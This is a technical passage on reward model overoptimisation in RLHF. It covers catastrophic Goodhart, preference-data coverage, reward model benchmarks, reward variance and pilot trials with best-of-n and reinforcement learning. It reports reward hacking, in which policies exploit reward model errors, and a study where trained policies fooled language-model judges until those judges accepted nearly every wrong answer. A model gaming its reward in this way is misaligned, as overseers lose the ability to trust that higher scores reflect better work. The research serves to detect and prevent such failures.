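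### Large errors and the limits of a KL penalty

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies how the frequency of very large errors affects the result of optimisation. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t, and light-tailed otherwise. The normal distribution is light-tailed. Financial returns are a standard example of heavy tails, with occasional gains and losses far larger than typical ones.

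If the base policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, another policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. Suppose a policy behaves like the base policy except that, with probability 1/t, it gives a response that scores above t. This adds at least about one point to the average proxy reward, however large t is. If p is the base policy's chance of scoring above t, the KL divergence is roughly (1/t) ln(1/(tp)).

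With a heavy tail such as p = 1/t³, the divergence is 0.08 nats for t = 100 and 0.002 nats for t = 10,000. With an exponential tail, p = e⁻ᵗ, it is 0.94 nats for t = 100 and stays close to 1 nat as t grows. Under a heavy tail, the policy can therefore get the same gain in proxy reward with less and less divergence by making the high-scoring responses rarer and more extreme. Increasing β, the strength of the KL penalty, does not prevent this, because the divergence can shrink faster than β grows. If the tail is heavy because of large errors, the true reward stays close to the base policy's, since nearly all the responses are unchanged. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

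They also proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the true reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise found that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimising the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Catastrophic Goodhart is closer to the weak form, because the policy ends up no better than the base policy but not necessarily worse.

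Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to find out which case applies to real reward models. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores of the written sequences were approximately normal, with no sign of heavy tails. For random tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked normal, but the larger model's were ambiguous.

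Sampling seldom reaches the extreme tail, so the researchers also ran an automated search for token sequences that the larger model would score highly. The best sequence it found was so improbable that using it for 1% of responses would increase the KL divergence from the reference policy by about 13 nats and raise the average proxy reward by less than 0.03. This is good evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in that model, though a stronger search might have found higher scores, and the researchers inferred the tail of the error from the tail of the reward rather than measuring it directly.

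### When light-tailed errors still do harm

Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall, but Kwa and colleagues' theorem appears to rule that out for reward models with light tails. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that a reward model's errors are not independent of quality. They also say OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

An example from their paper shows that even a slight dependence between the error and the true reward can cause large losses. The true reward is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model scores a response exactly right if its true reward is more than one standard deviation from the mean. Otherwise, it adds a random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Its scores are therefore right on average at every level of true reward, and its errors are light-tailed.

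Responses that score at least 1 have an average true reward of about 0.7. For responses that score at least 3, the average is about 0.3, because almost all of them are middling responses that the reward model happened to overrate. The average never exceeds 1, however high the threshold. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but under its assumptions the limit is 1.) Selecting for high scores therefore favours whatever kind of response the reward model scores least reliably, even if the model has no bias for or against it. Majka and El-Mhamdi have since proposed a formal account that does not assume independence, in *The Strong, weak and benign Goodhart's law*.

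### Using up the improvements that the proxy gets right

Overoptimisation can also occur with no noise and no unfamiliar responses. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this geometrically, describing a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. Average reward is a linear function of these frequencies, and the possible policies form a region with flat sides.

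The simplest case has one prompt and three possible responses, A, B and C. Their proxy rewards are 1, 0.8 and 0, and their true rewards are 0.6, 1 and 0. The reward model correctly scores C far below the others but wrongly scores A above B. The possible policies form a triangle, and each corner is the policy that always gives one of the three responses.

A policy that starts with a one-third chance of each response has a true reward of 0.53. The steepest way to raise the proxy reward is mostly to take probability away from C. When C's probability reaches zero, A has 56% and B 44%, and the true reward has risen to 0.78. The policy can then raise the proxy reward further only by moving probability from B to A, which lowers the true reward to 0.6 once A has all of it. The true reward rises at first because the benefit of correctly scoring C low outweighs the harm of wrongly scoring A above B,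 and it falls after C is gone because only the error still affects the policy.

In larger problems, a policy reaches many such boundaries. It has to change direction at each one, and the new direction may lower the true reward. This becomes more likely as optimisation continues, because the gain in proxy reward per unit of movement shrinks. It is less likely when the angle between the proxy and true rewards is small.

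If we know an upper limit θ on that angle, we can stop before any harm starts, by stopping once the gain in proxy reward per unit of movement falls below sin θ times its greatest possible value. In the example, the angle is 34 degrees, so the threshold is 0.42. The gain per unit falls from 0.75 to 0.14 when C runs out, so the rule stops the policy exactly at its peak.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds, such as grids and random networks of up to 512 states, with randomly generated true and proxy rewards. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. Their stopping rule prevented every fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule must prevent a fall for every possible true reward within the given angle of the proxy, so it often stops training while the actual true reward is still rising.

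One commenter on the blog post *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, which introduces the paper, objected that Goodhart's law concerns generalisation, not approximation. The commenter argued that a proxy that is nearly right everywhere is safe to optimise, and that the famous failures involve proxies that are badly wrong in some region. One of the researchers replied that the angle gives equal weight to all situations and actions, and conceded that this is probably far from the mix any real policy meets. Two rewards can therefore look close on ordinary behaviour and still be far apart by this measure. Another reader doubted that training a language model resembles following the steepest path across such a region. The three-response example holds despite these objections, but the 19.3% is not an estimate of how often language models overoptimise.

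### Many comparisons of the wrong pairs

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that whether enough data will make the reward model's errors too small to matter depends on which responses people compare. Their example has four possible responses, and the reward model only has to learn the value of two features. We can think of the features as a boastful tone, with a true value of −1, and a cited source, worth 0.1.

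| Response | Boastful tone | Cited source | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | −0.9 |
| 2 | yes | no | −1.0 |
| 3 | no | no | 0.0 |
| 4 | no | yes | 0.1 |

The best response is the fourth. The data contain any number of comparisons between responses 1 and 2, which measure the value of a source very precisely, but only one comparison, between 2 and 3, that gives information about tone. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the person making that comparison prefers the boastful response with probability 1/(1 + e), or 27%. If that happens, the fitted reward model gives boastfulness a positive value. The policy that maximises the learned reward then chooses response 1 or 2 and loses at least a full point of true reward.

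Zhu and colleagues showed that the expected regret is at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons greater than one. Yet the reward model's predictions become nearly perfect on fresh comparisons from the same source, because almost all of those comparisons are between responses 1 and 2. The data lack coverage, meaning that they poorly represent some of the responses the optimised policy may produce. A more cautious training method, which penalises poorly covered responses, succeeds on the same data.

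The example is extreme because only one comparison is informative, however much the rest of the data grows. With 25 comparisons between responses 2 and 3, the chance that most of them favour boastfulness is under 1%. Every feature that optimisation could exploit therefore needs enough comparisons to show whether it is good or bad, though coverage doesn't have to be even. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) finds overoptimisation from limited data in an even simpler setting, where each response has its own separate score. If a response has won its only comparison, raising its score always improves the fit, so the data puts no limit on the score.

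### How far the worst cases apply in practice

Measured losses are usually far below the ceiling. Best-of-n at n = 60,000 can multiply errors by up to 173, yet Gao and colleagues' gentle curve still fitted the gold reward there. Frequent errors like the one in the opening example would have made the gold reward deviate from that curve. Their proxies probably had few such errors, or few that the gold model could detect.

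Training also can't exploit an error until the policy samples a response that contains it. In a run that samples a million responses from something close to the base policy, a flaw that affects one response in 10,000 turns up about 100 times, while a response with a probability of one in a trillion will almost certainly never appear. Catastrophic Goodhart depends on extremely rare responses, and Kwa and colleagues point out that the policies in their proof are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that training may not reach them.

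A series of small updates can make a very rare response common if each update raises the score a little. An error that grows gradually, such as a score that keeps rising as answers get longer or more flattering, is therefore easier to find through training than an isolated error of the same size.

The reassuring theorems are no closer to practice than those showing that small errors can cause large losses. The guarantee for light-tailed errors assumes that the errors are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate this assumption. The stopping rule requires a limit on an angle that nobody knows how to measure reliably for a language model. Some errors are also harmless in training or even help it, as the next section explains.

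Developers can act most directly on the coverage result, because they choose which responses people compare. The chi-squared bound is harder to use because, as Tang and colleagues note, developers cannot normally work out a reward model's root-mean-square error from preference labels, even on its own training data. A developer who knows only the ranking accuracy therefore cannot calculate the bound, let alone how much optimisation is safe.

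## What held-out accuracy shows about a reward model

Before training a policy against a reward model, developers usually measure the model's ranking accuracy on held-out comparisons. This takes little compute because it involves no policy training, and it gives direct evidence of how well the model agrees with preference labels on comparisons of that kind. Several teams have tested whether accuracy also predicts policy improvement by optimising policies against many reward models and comparing the results.

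### Held-out comparisons and calibration

A sound test set uses prompts that appear nowhere in the training data. When people rank several responses to one prompt, the resulting pairs share responses. If a developer randomly splits these pairs between training and testing, nearly the same comparison can end up in both, which inflates held-out accuracy.

Even a perfect reward model can't reach 100% accuracy on held-out comparisons, because people disagree about which response is better. When the true rewards of two responses differ by 1, people choose the better one 73% of the time, so an accuracy of 70% on such pairs is close to the ceiling. The same accuracy would be poor on pairs where the better response is obvious.

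Developers may also check calibration, which is how well the predicted probabilities match people's choices. When a well-calibrated reward model predicts an 80% chance that people will choose the higher-scoring response, they choose it about 80% of the time. The expected calibration error is the average gap between predictions and outcomes across groups of pairs with similar predicted probabilities, weighted by group size.

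Good calibration means a developer can read score differences as probabilities, at least for responses like those in the test. Calibration has little to do with which responses optimisation will favour. Doubling every score makes the predictions more extreme and can ruin the calibration, but best-of-n still picks the same responses.

### Public benchmarks

*RewardBench* (2024) introduced a widely used public test of reward models that covers chat, reasoning and safety. Each prompt comes with a chosen and a rejected response. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor, on which leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the original. Researchers still use it, and *Diffusion Reward Models*, published in September 2026, describes it among its benchmarks.

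RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are previously unreleased questions from chatbot users. In five of its six domains, each prompt has one correct response and three wrong ones, and the reward model gets credit only if it scores the correct one highest. Guessing yields 25%. A reward model with an independent 90% chance of scoring the correct response above each wrong one would get 73%, so these scores are not comparable with accuracy on pairs.

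Five of the six domains are factuality, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and following precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". The sixth, called Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score "red" and "green" about equally and both above any wrong answer. Ties is the only domain where the size of the differences between scores matters as well as the order of the scores.

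The best model at release scored 84.1 overall, with 98.4 for staying on topic but only 66.3 for precise instructions. The overall score is the unweighted average of the domain scores, so the 102 Ties prompts together count as much as the 495 prompts on staying on topic. Its sampling error is roughly 1 point, so a half-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

A high score is evidence that a reward model can tell good responses from bad ones written by 20 different models, some of which were instructed to make subtle mistakes. During policy training, the reward model must instead distinguish between responses from a single policy, which change as the policy learns what scores well.

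*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that comes closer to this task, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). One part consists of 16,038 comparisons by visitors to Chatbot Arena, where people choose between anonymous responses from two language models. The other has 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, each with 32 responses from the same language model. Given a right and a wrong response, the best reward model picked the right one 69% of the time. A baseline based on verbosity did so 46% of the time, and only 31% on code.

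With 32 responses per prompt, Frick and colleagues could also measure how often best-of-n selected a correct response as n grew. On one set of coding problems, many reward models showed overoptimisation. This tests the improvement claim directly, but only for best-of-n with four language models. The team considered the shift in the policy very similar to that in PPO training, but best-of-32 moves a policy by at most 2.5 nats, well short of the 10 nats that OpenAI typically reached with reinforcement learning before quality fell. Frick and colleagues also discarded most prompts that a model answered correctly more than 90% of the time, where a rare wrong answer with a high score would be easiest to overlook.

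### Similar accuracy, different policies

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) measures how well accuracy predicts the result of optimisation. The researchers trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, on training sets with different numbers of randomly reversed labels. They optimised a policy against each reward model, using both best-of-n and PPO without a KL penalty. Each reward model then served as the gold model for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs of gold and proxy.

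For each pair, they divided the gain in gold reward from optimising the proxy by the gain from optimising the gold model with the same settings. A low result means high regret. For example, if optimising the proxy raises gold reward by 1.5 points and optimising the gold model raises it by 2, the result is 75%.

Accuracy on RewardBench correlated with this measure at 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO. Differences in accuracy therefore explain about 57% of the variation in results for best-of-n and 41% for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could still produce very different policies. Real reward models also differ in size, architecture and data, so accuracy may predict less when a developer chooses among them.

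Wen and colleagues looked for test sets that would predict the results better:

- Five responses per prompt worked slightly better than two. With the best statistic, the rank correlation rose from 0.64 to 0.68 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.69 for PPO. For the same number of human comparisons, extra responses helped with best-of-n but not significantly with PPO.
- For best-of-n, the most informative pairs set a middling response against a poor one. For PPO they set a very good response against a middling one, probably because PPO moves the policy further, to where most of its responses are good.
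- Matching the prompts mattered. For PPO, the rank correlation weakened as the researchers reworded more of the test prompts, even when the meaning stayed the same.
- Taking the responses from the policy's own starting model did not consistently help.

Expected calibration error was almost useless as a predictor, with rank correlations of 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO.

Accuracy would be enough if the regressional effect described earlier were the only problem. If the true reward and an independent error are normally distributed, with standard deviations σ_X and σ_Z, the probability A of ranking two random responses correctly is

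$$A = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{\sigma_X}{\sigma_Z}$$

and the expected gain in true reward for each extra point of proxy reward is

$$\sin^2\!\left(\pi\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)$$

Wen and colleagues solved this relationship numerically, but it has this simple form. The gain per point is 0.35 at 70% accuracy, 0.65 at 80% and 0.90 at 90%.

Wen and colleagues' experiments did not always follow this pattern, in which true reward never falls. Gold reward hardly fell under any proxy when the gold model was trained on unaltered labels, but it fell noticeably under nearly all of them when the gold model was trained with 15% of labels reversed. Some proxies in the two cases had similar accuracy, so accuracy alone could not have shown which were safe to optimise.

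### Benchmark scores compared with trained policies

Frick and colleagues trained the same base language model against several reward models and used human votes on Chatbot Arena to judge the resulting policies, whereas most such studies use a gold model or a language-model judge. Among top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce policies that people liked less. This may be partly because the top scores were close together, and small differences in score are weak evidence that one reward model is better than another. The researchers report that scores on their own benchmark do correlate with the votes.

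Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores correlated strongly with best-of-n performance. For PPO, the score was helpful but not enough to choose a reward model. A policy could turn out much worse if its reward model came from a different family of language models than its own, even if that reward model scored highly. Malik and colleagues therefore advise against simply taking the top model on the leaderboard.

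In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) ran best-of-n with 14 reward models on 500 mathematics problems, with n up to 1,024. They plotted proxy reward and true quality against the square root of the KL divergence, and measured overoptimisation as the area between the two curves divided by the area under the true-quality curve. This measure predicted the performance of PPO policies fairly well, with an r² (the share of variation that a straight line explains) above 0.7. But calculating it for one reward model takes more than 500,000 responses, so they compared 16 ways of building a benchmark to find a small test set that would predict it.

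The table gives the r² between accuracy on some of these test sets and the measure of overoptimisation. The policy is specialised in mathematics, and the true reward is whether its answers are correct.

| Correct responses | Wrong responses | r² |
|---|---|---|
| One written by a person | One from a GPT-4 model without RLHF | 0.03 |
| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a GPT-4 model without RLHF | 0.18 |
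| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three versions of one response in different styles | 0.21 |
| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.92 |
| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

RewardBench uses the design in the top row for mathematics. Its human solutions averaged 219 tokens, compared with 407 for machine-written ones, so a reward model could often tell them apart by length without checking the mathematics. Using varied mistakes from many models gave much better predictions than restyling a single mistake.

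The benchmark designs that best predicted overoptimisation were not the best at predicting PPO results. One design had an r² close to 0.9 for overoptimisation but only 0.74 for PPO results, while another exceeded 0.83 for PPO results. Kim and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law and recommend using how well a benchmark predicts overoptimisation as a check on the benchmark, not as a target.

The study's measure also does not distinguish harmful cases from harmless ones. It equals 1 if the proxy reward always rises twice as fast as the true reward and neither falls, but it also equals 1 in some cases where the policy gets worse. The study's advice on test sets is most reliable for mathematics, where answers are clearly right or wrong. The advice also worked for code in a smaller trial with nine reward models, but the results for safety were less clear.

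### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Reinforcement learning relies on differences in score between the policy's own responses. If the likely responses all score nearly the same, training hardly changes the policy, even when the reward model ranks them perfectly. Suppose a perfectly accurate reward model scores three typical answers 2.00, 2.01 and 2.02, and scores gibberish that the policy never writes −5. Training on these scores would barely improve the policy. Rescaling them to a standard range wouldn't help, because the gap between the gibberish and the typical answers would take up most of the range.

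*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) relates training time to reward variance, the average squared difference between the scores of the policy's responses to a prompt and their mean. It proves that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time becomes ten times as long, whatever the reward model's accuracy. The paper also constructs a reward model that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly but trains the policy quickly, because it scores one very good response far above the rest.

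To test this, they trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They made a sixth by compressing the gold model's scores without changing their order. They then trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters against each of the six, and against the gold model.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
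|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses only | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback only | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Gold model with compressed scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

Training against the compressed gold model raised gold reward much more slowly than training against less accurate models. During the first couple of passes through the data, training against an imperfect proxy even raised gold reward faster than training against the gold model.

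After one pass, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from only six reward models, including one designed to have low variance, so they illustrate the theorem but are poor estimates of how much variance matters in practice.

High variance does not make a reward model safe. When training continued, gold reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect proxies and could fall. In a second experiment, with public reward models, the one with the highest variance raised the proxy reward most, but its inaccuracy kept the gold reward from rising as much. Low variance explains why progress is slow, but it does not explain overoptimisation.

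Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so their variance doesn't matter, and a perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best of the n responses. This may help explain why Wen and colleagues found that accuracy predicted best-of-n results better than PPO results.

A developer can easily measure reward variance by sampling several responses to each training prompt from the base policy, scoring them, and checking how far apart the scores are. The developer has to repeat the measurement for each new policy, because a reward model that separates one policy's responses well may give nearly equal scores to another's.

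### Errors that help and errors that do no harm

Ranking accuracy gives equal weight to every pair ranked in the wrong order. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) proved that some errors make no difference to reinforcement learning and others speed it up. In the simplest version of their model, each response has a logit, which is its log-probability up to a constant shared by all responses. Training changes this logit at a rate equal to the response's probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the policy's average score.

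Suppose a policy gives the best response with probability 5%, a mediocre one with probability 50%, and each of three bad ones with probability 15%. The true reward is 1 for the best response, 0.8 for the mediocre one, and −1 for each bad one.

| Response | Rate of change with correct scores | Rate of change if the mediocre response scores −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.05 | 0.095 |
| Mediocre | 0.40 | −0.05 |
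| Each bad one | −0.15 | −0.015 |

With correct scores, the mediocre response gains eight times as fast as the best one because the policy already gives it so often. The best response becomes even rarer, and training can stall for a long time while the policy mostly gives the mediocre response. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response as badly as the bad ones, the policy moves straight towards the best response. The mistake lowers ranking accuracy but helps training. For the same reason, giving a bad but common response a middling score can stall training, even if the best response still scores highest.

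Errors on responses that score below the policy's average are usually harmless, because training makes those responses less likely anyway. They are harmful when the response is actually the best one.

Shang and colleagues also proved that errors on sufficiently improbable responses have a negligible effect. This is consistent with the earlier example, in which a rare error ruined best-of-n, because their guarantee requires the responses' initial probability to be exponentially smaller the longer training lasts. With features of length 1 and errors of size 2, the theorem guarantees a policy within 1% of the correct one (in total variation distance) only if that probability is at most about 5 in 10 million for one unit of training time, or 2 in 100 billion for two. The theorem also covers only reinforcement learning on one prompt, with a simplified policy and exact gradients.

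### Harm-aware accuracy

Based on this theory, Shang and colleagues proposed harm-aware accuracy. It counts a comparison as correct if the preferred response scores higher, as usual, or if every rejected response scores below the policy's average for that prompt. Suppose the policy's average score is 2, the preferred response scores 0.5 and the rejected one scores 1. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error, but harm-aware accuracy counts it as correct because training tends to make both responses less likely. They estimated the average from ten responses per prompt, sampled from the policy.

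In one experiment, four small language models were each trained against 13 public reward models, with another reward model as the gold model. Harm-aware accuracy typically predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative. Giving more weight to responses that the policy was likely to write did not consistently help.

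The researchers also had GPT models compare each policy's responses from before and after training. The table shows the trained policy's win rate for four of the reward models. Accuracy here is agreement with the gold model on the training prompts.

| Reward model | Accuracy | RewardBench 2 score | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | OLMo 1B | Qwen 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 85% | – | 74% | 74% | 62% | 96% |
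| internlm2-1.8b | 83% | 39.0 | 1% | 70% | 63% | 19% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 84.1 | 70% | 68% | 61% | 96% |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 78% | 30.6 | 73% | 77% | 64% | 92% |

Each figure comes from one training run and 500 prompts, so differences of a few points may be chance. The failures of internlm2-1.8b are far too large to be chance. It was more accurate than most other reward models, yet it ruined the smaller Llama policy and badly damaged the Qwen one. With the OLMo policy, it produced the largest gain in gold reward of all 13 reward models. Harm-aware accuracy would not have revealed the risk, since internlm2-1.8b scored a middling 85% on it with the smaller Llama policy.

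internlm2-1.8b looked doubtful on RewardBench 2, but RM-Gemma-2B looked worse, even though it did well with all four policies. When Shang and colleagues measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 prompts instead of the training prompts, it predicted the gain in gold reward much worse, with negative correlations. The benchmark's prompts and responses were probably too unlike those in training. Disagreement about which responses are good cannot be the reason, because Shang and colleagues had relabelled the benchmark's responses with the gold model.

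These training runs were short, with two passes over about 10,000 prompts, and used a KL penalty. Apart from the runs that collapsed, they mostly show which reward models give quick early gains rather than which would still be safe after much more optimisation.

### Rewording, statistical audits and reward distances

Developers can also test whether a reward model responds to meaning or to surface features. They change the wording, spelling or layout of a held-out pair of responses without changing which one is better, then check whether the model still ranks them the same way. If the ranking changes, a policy may be able to raise its score through style alone. Malik and colleagues cite reWordBench, a 2025 benchmark of this kind, as evidence that reward models are surprisingly brittle.

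A statistical audit can help show whether such a change in ranking is systematic. Suppose a reward model ranks 800 of 1,000 pairs correctly before the responses are reworded and 770 afterwards. Treated as two separate samples, these results differ by only 1.6 standard errors, which could be chance. But if 50 pairs went from right to wrong and only 20 from wrong to right, the imbalance is 3.6 standard errors, which is strong evidence of a real weakness. The *Reward Auditor* framework (2025) applies similar hypothesis tests to reward models. An auditor who tries many kinds of rewording needs a stricter threshold, because at the usual 5% level about one in 20 harmless changes will look significant.

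Another approach is to measure the distance between two reward functions without training a policy. One such distance first removes differences that cannot affect which policy is best, such as a constant added to every score on a prompt, and then calculates

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of scores. The distance is 0 if they are equivalent and 1 if they are exact opposites.

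The distance depends heavily on which responses one uses to calculate it. In the earlier example of cooking answers, the distance between the true value and a reward model that favours longer answers is 0.04 if lengths are spread evenly between 30 and 200 words. If they are spread evenly between 30 and 2,000 words, the distance is 0.98 and the correlation is −0.92.

Some measures of the distance between reward functions guarantee a limit on regret. But as Wen and colleagues point out, calculating them requires the true reward function, which nobody has for human preferences. A developer can use a gold model instead, but then the distance cannot reveal mistakes that the gold model shares with the learned reward. Shang and colleagues add that such distances do not account for how training proceeds. Two reward functions can have the same optimal policy, yet training on one can take far longer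 to reach it.

### A checklist for validation

A developer can make all of these checks before optimising a policy.

| Check | What a good result makes unlikely | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy on new prompts from the same source | The reward model only memorised its training comparisons | Errors on unfamiliar responses, and rare errors: a fault that appears in none of 3,000 responses could still affect 1 in 1,000 |
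| Accuracy on the training prompts, with several of the base policy's responses to each | The reward model is weak on the prompts and responses where training starts | Errors on the responses the policy will write later |
| Calibration | Score differences are misleading as probabilities on familiar responses | How much the policy will improve |
| A public benchmark, read domain by domain | The reward model lacks a skill that the benchmark covers | Whether it suits this policy and these prompts |
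| Reward variance under the base policy | Training will be slow because likely responses score almost the same | Whether higher scores mean better responses |
| Reworded pairs, with a paired statistical test | The ranking depends on the surface features tested | Features that nobody thought to test |
| Distance from a gold model | The two disagree widely on the responses sampled | Mistakes they share, and disagreement on other responses |

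## Testing a reward model by optimising against it

Every check in the table above uses responses written before training begins. To examine responses written after that point, a developer can optimise a policy against the reward model on a small scale and have an independent judge assess the results. The judge may be a group of people or a model, provided that its scores aren't used to train the policy or choose its checkpoints.

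A small demonstration uses mathematics problems with known answers. A weak language model writes many solutions to each problem. A classifier trained on about 15,000 pairs of right and wrong solutions to other problems scores them, and best-of-n keeps the highest-scoring one. As n grows, the share of correct answers often rises and then falls, even though the experimenter had tuned the classifier for accuracy on held-out solutions.

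### The trial in order

A trial for a language model can follow five steps.

1. Fix the base policy, prompts, optimiser, reward model and optimisation budget, and write down the decision rule.
2. Run a best-of-n sweep, and plot the proxy reward and the independent judge's scores against n.
3. Run a short reinforcement learning pilot from the same base policy, and judge several checkpoints.
4. Continue the pilot past the intended budget to find where quality falls.
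5. Judge the policy at the intended budget on new prompts, and apply the rule.

The first step should cover details that look harmless, such as the format of the reward model's input. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) ran best-of-n on 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When one reward model received both question and answer, accuracy peaked at n = 64, with no significant fall by n = 256. When it received only the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and then fell by 6 percentage points. Masking the question but keeping the usual chat format largely removed the fall, so the missing question can't fully explain it, and the altered format probably contributed.

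A trial should also generate responses in the same way as the finished product will, because sampling settings can change the measured improvement. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies on school mathematics problems. The reward came from language models that judged whether each solution was right without seeing the correct answer. After 50 steps, one policy's accuracy had risen by 13 points when it sampled its answers at random, but by only 0.4 points when it always chose the most likely next token. The policy had become more consistent without becoming noticeably better at mathematics.

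### The best-of-n sweep

One batch of responses per prompt is enough for the whole sweep, because the weighting method of Gao and colleagues gives an unbiased estimate for every n up to the batch size. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of responses at percentile u of the proxy reward. The expected true reward of best-of-n is then

$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

Best-of-64 draws half of its picks from the top 1.1% of proxy scores, so most of the judging effort should go there. Gui and colleagues proved that V(n) can fall only if Q falls somewhere, and that V(n) never has more peaks and troughs than Q.

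They also proved that a fault confined to the top fraction δ of scores can change V(n) by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ times the range of the true reward. A fault in one response in 10,000, like the invented court cases in the earlier example, hardly matters at n = 64 but can dominate at n = 10,000. A curve that is still rising at n = 64 is therefore weak evidence about n = 10,000, and no batch can show that an n larger than the batch is safe.

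Gui and colleagues applied this analysis to 13 learned reward models on the five tasks with checkable answers in the Preference Proxy Evaluations benchmark. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of responses was worse than average, and all six involved writing code. With one reward model, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and was 5.9 points lower at n = 32. With three others, best-of-n reduced accuracy from the start, and best-of-32 was 7.6 to 17.1 points worse than a single random response. A sweep should therefore include n = 1, or the developer may not notice that every larger n is worse than no optimisation. Ranking accuracy predicted these failures about as well as the quality of the top-scoring responses did, but it couldn't show at which n they would appear.

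A generative reward model may give the same response a different score each time, so the highest-scoring of several responses tends to look better than it is. If 16 responses are equally good and their scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score will on average be 1.77 above the true value. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) shows that scoring the winning response again, and evaluating it only by the new score, removes this error. A new score from the same model still contains that model's biases, so the developer also needs an independent judge.

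### The reinforcement learning pilot

Best-of-n can move a policy by only a few nats at practical values of n, so a developer who plans to use reinforcement learning also needs to run a pilot with it. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a short pilot to compare four generative reward models. They trained the same 4-billion-parameter policy against each for 100 steps, using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. All four policies gained 3.6 to 6.2 points on a chat benchmark judged by another language model. On a test of precise instruction-following, one gained about 2 points and the other three lost about 1 point, which may be chance.

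If the policy doesn't improve, the reward model may be at fault, or the training recipe may be too weak. Where correct answers are available, a control run with the true reward can distinguish these causes. Wang tested 12 pairs of policy and judge, and accuracy never rose by more than 4 points, although the judges accepted more and more of the answers. In the worst case, the accuracy of a policy with 0.5 billion parameters fell from 33% to 2%, while its judge ended up accepting every answer.

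When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained 5.4 points, so the judges had caused its lack of progress. The smaller one gained only 2.2 points, with a confidence interval from −1.5 to 5.9. We can therefore learn little about the judges from its failure to improve, but we can learn something from its collapse under the weak ones.

A pilot also needs more than one run. In four runs with the same policy and judge, Wang recorded when the judge began to accept half of the wrong answers it would have rejected at the start. One run reached that point at step 119. The other three ended without reaching it, two at step 150 and one at step 250.

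### Pushing past the budget

A policy that is still improving at the intended budget might be far from its peak or just short of it. Continuing the pilot past that budget shows how much room there is. If quality starts to fall at 1.2 times the intended KL divergence, ordinary variation between runs could be enough to lower quality, whereas a peak at three times the intended KL divergence leaves a useful margin.

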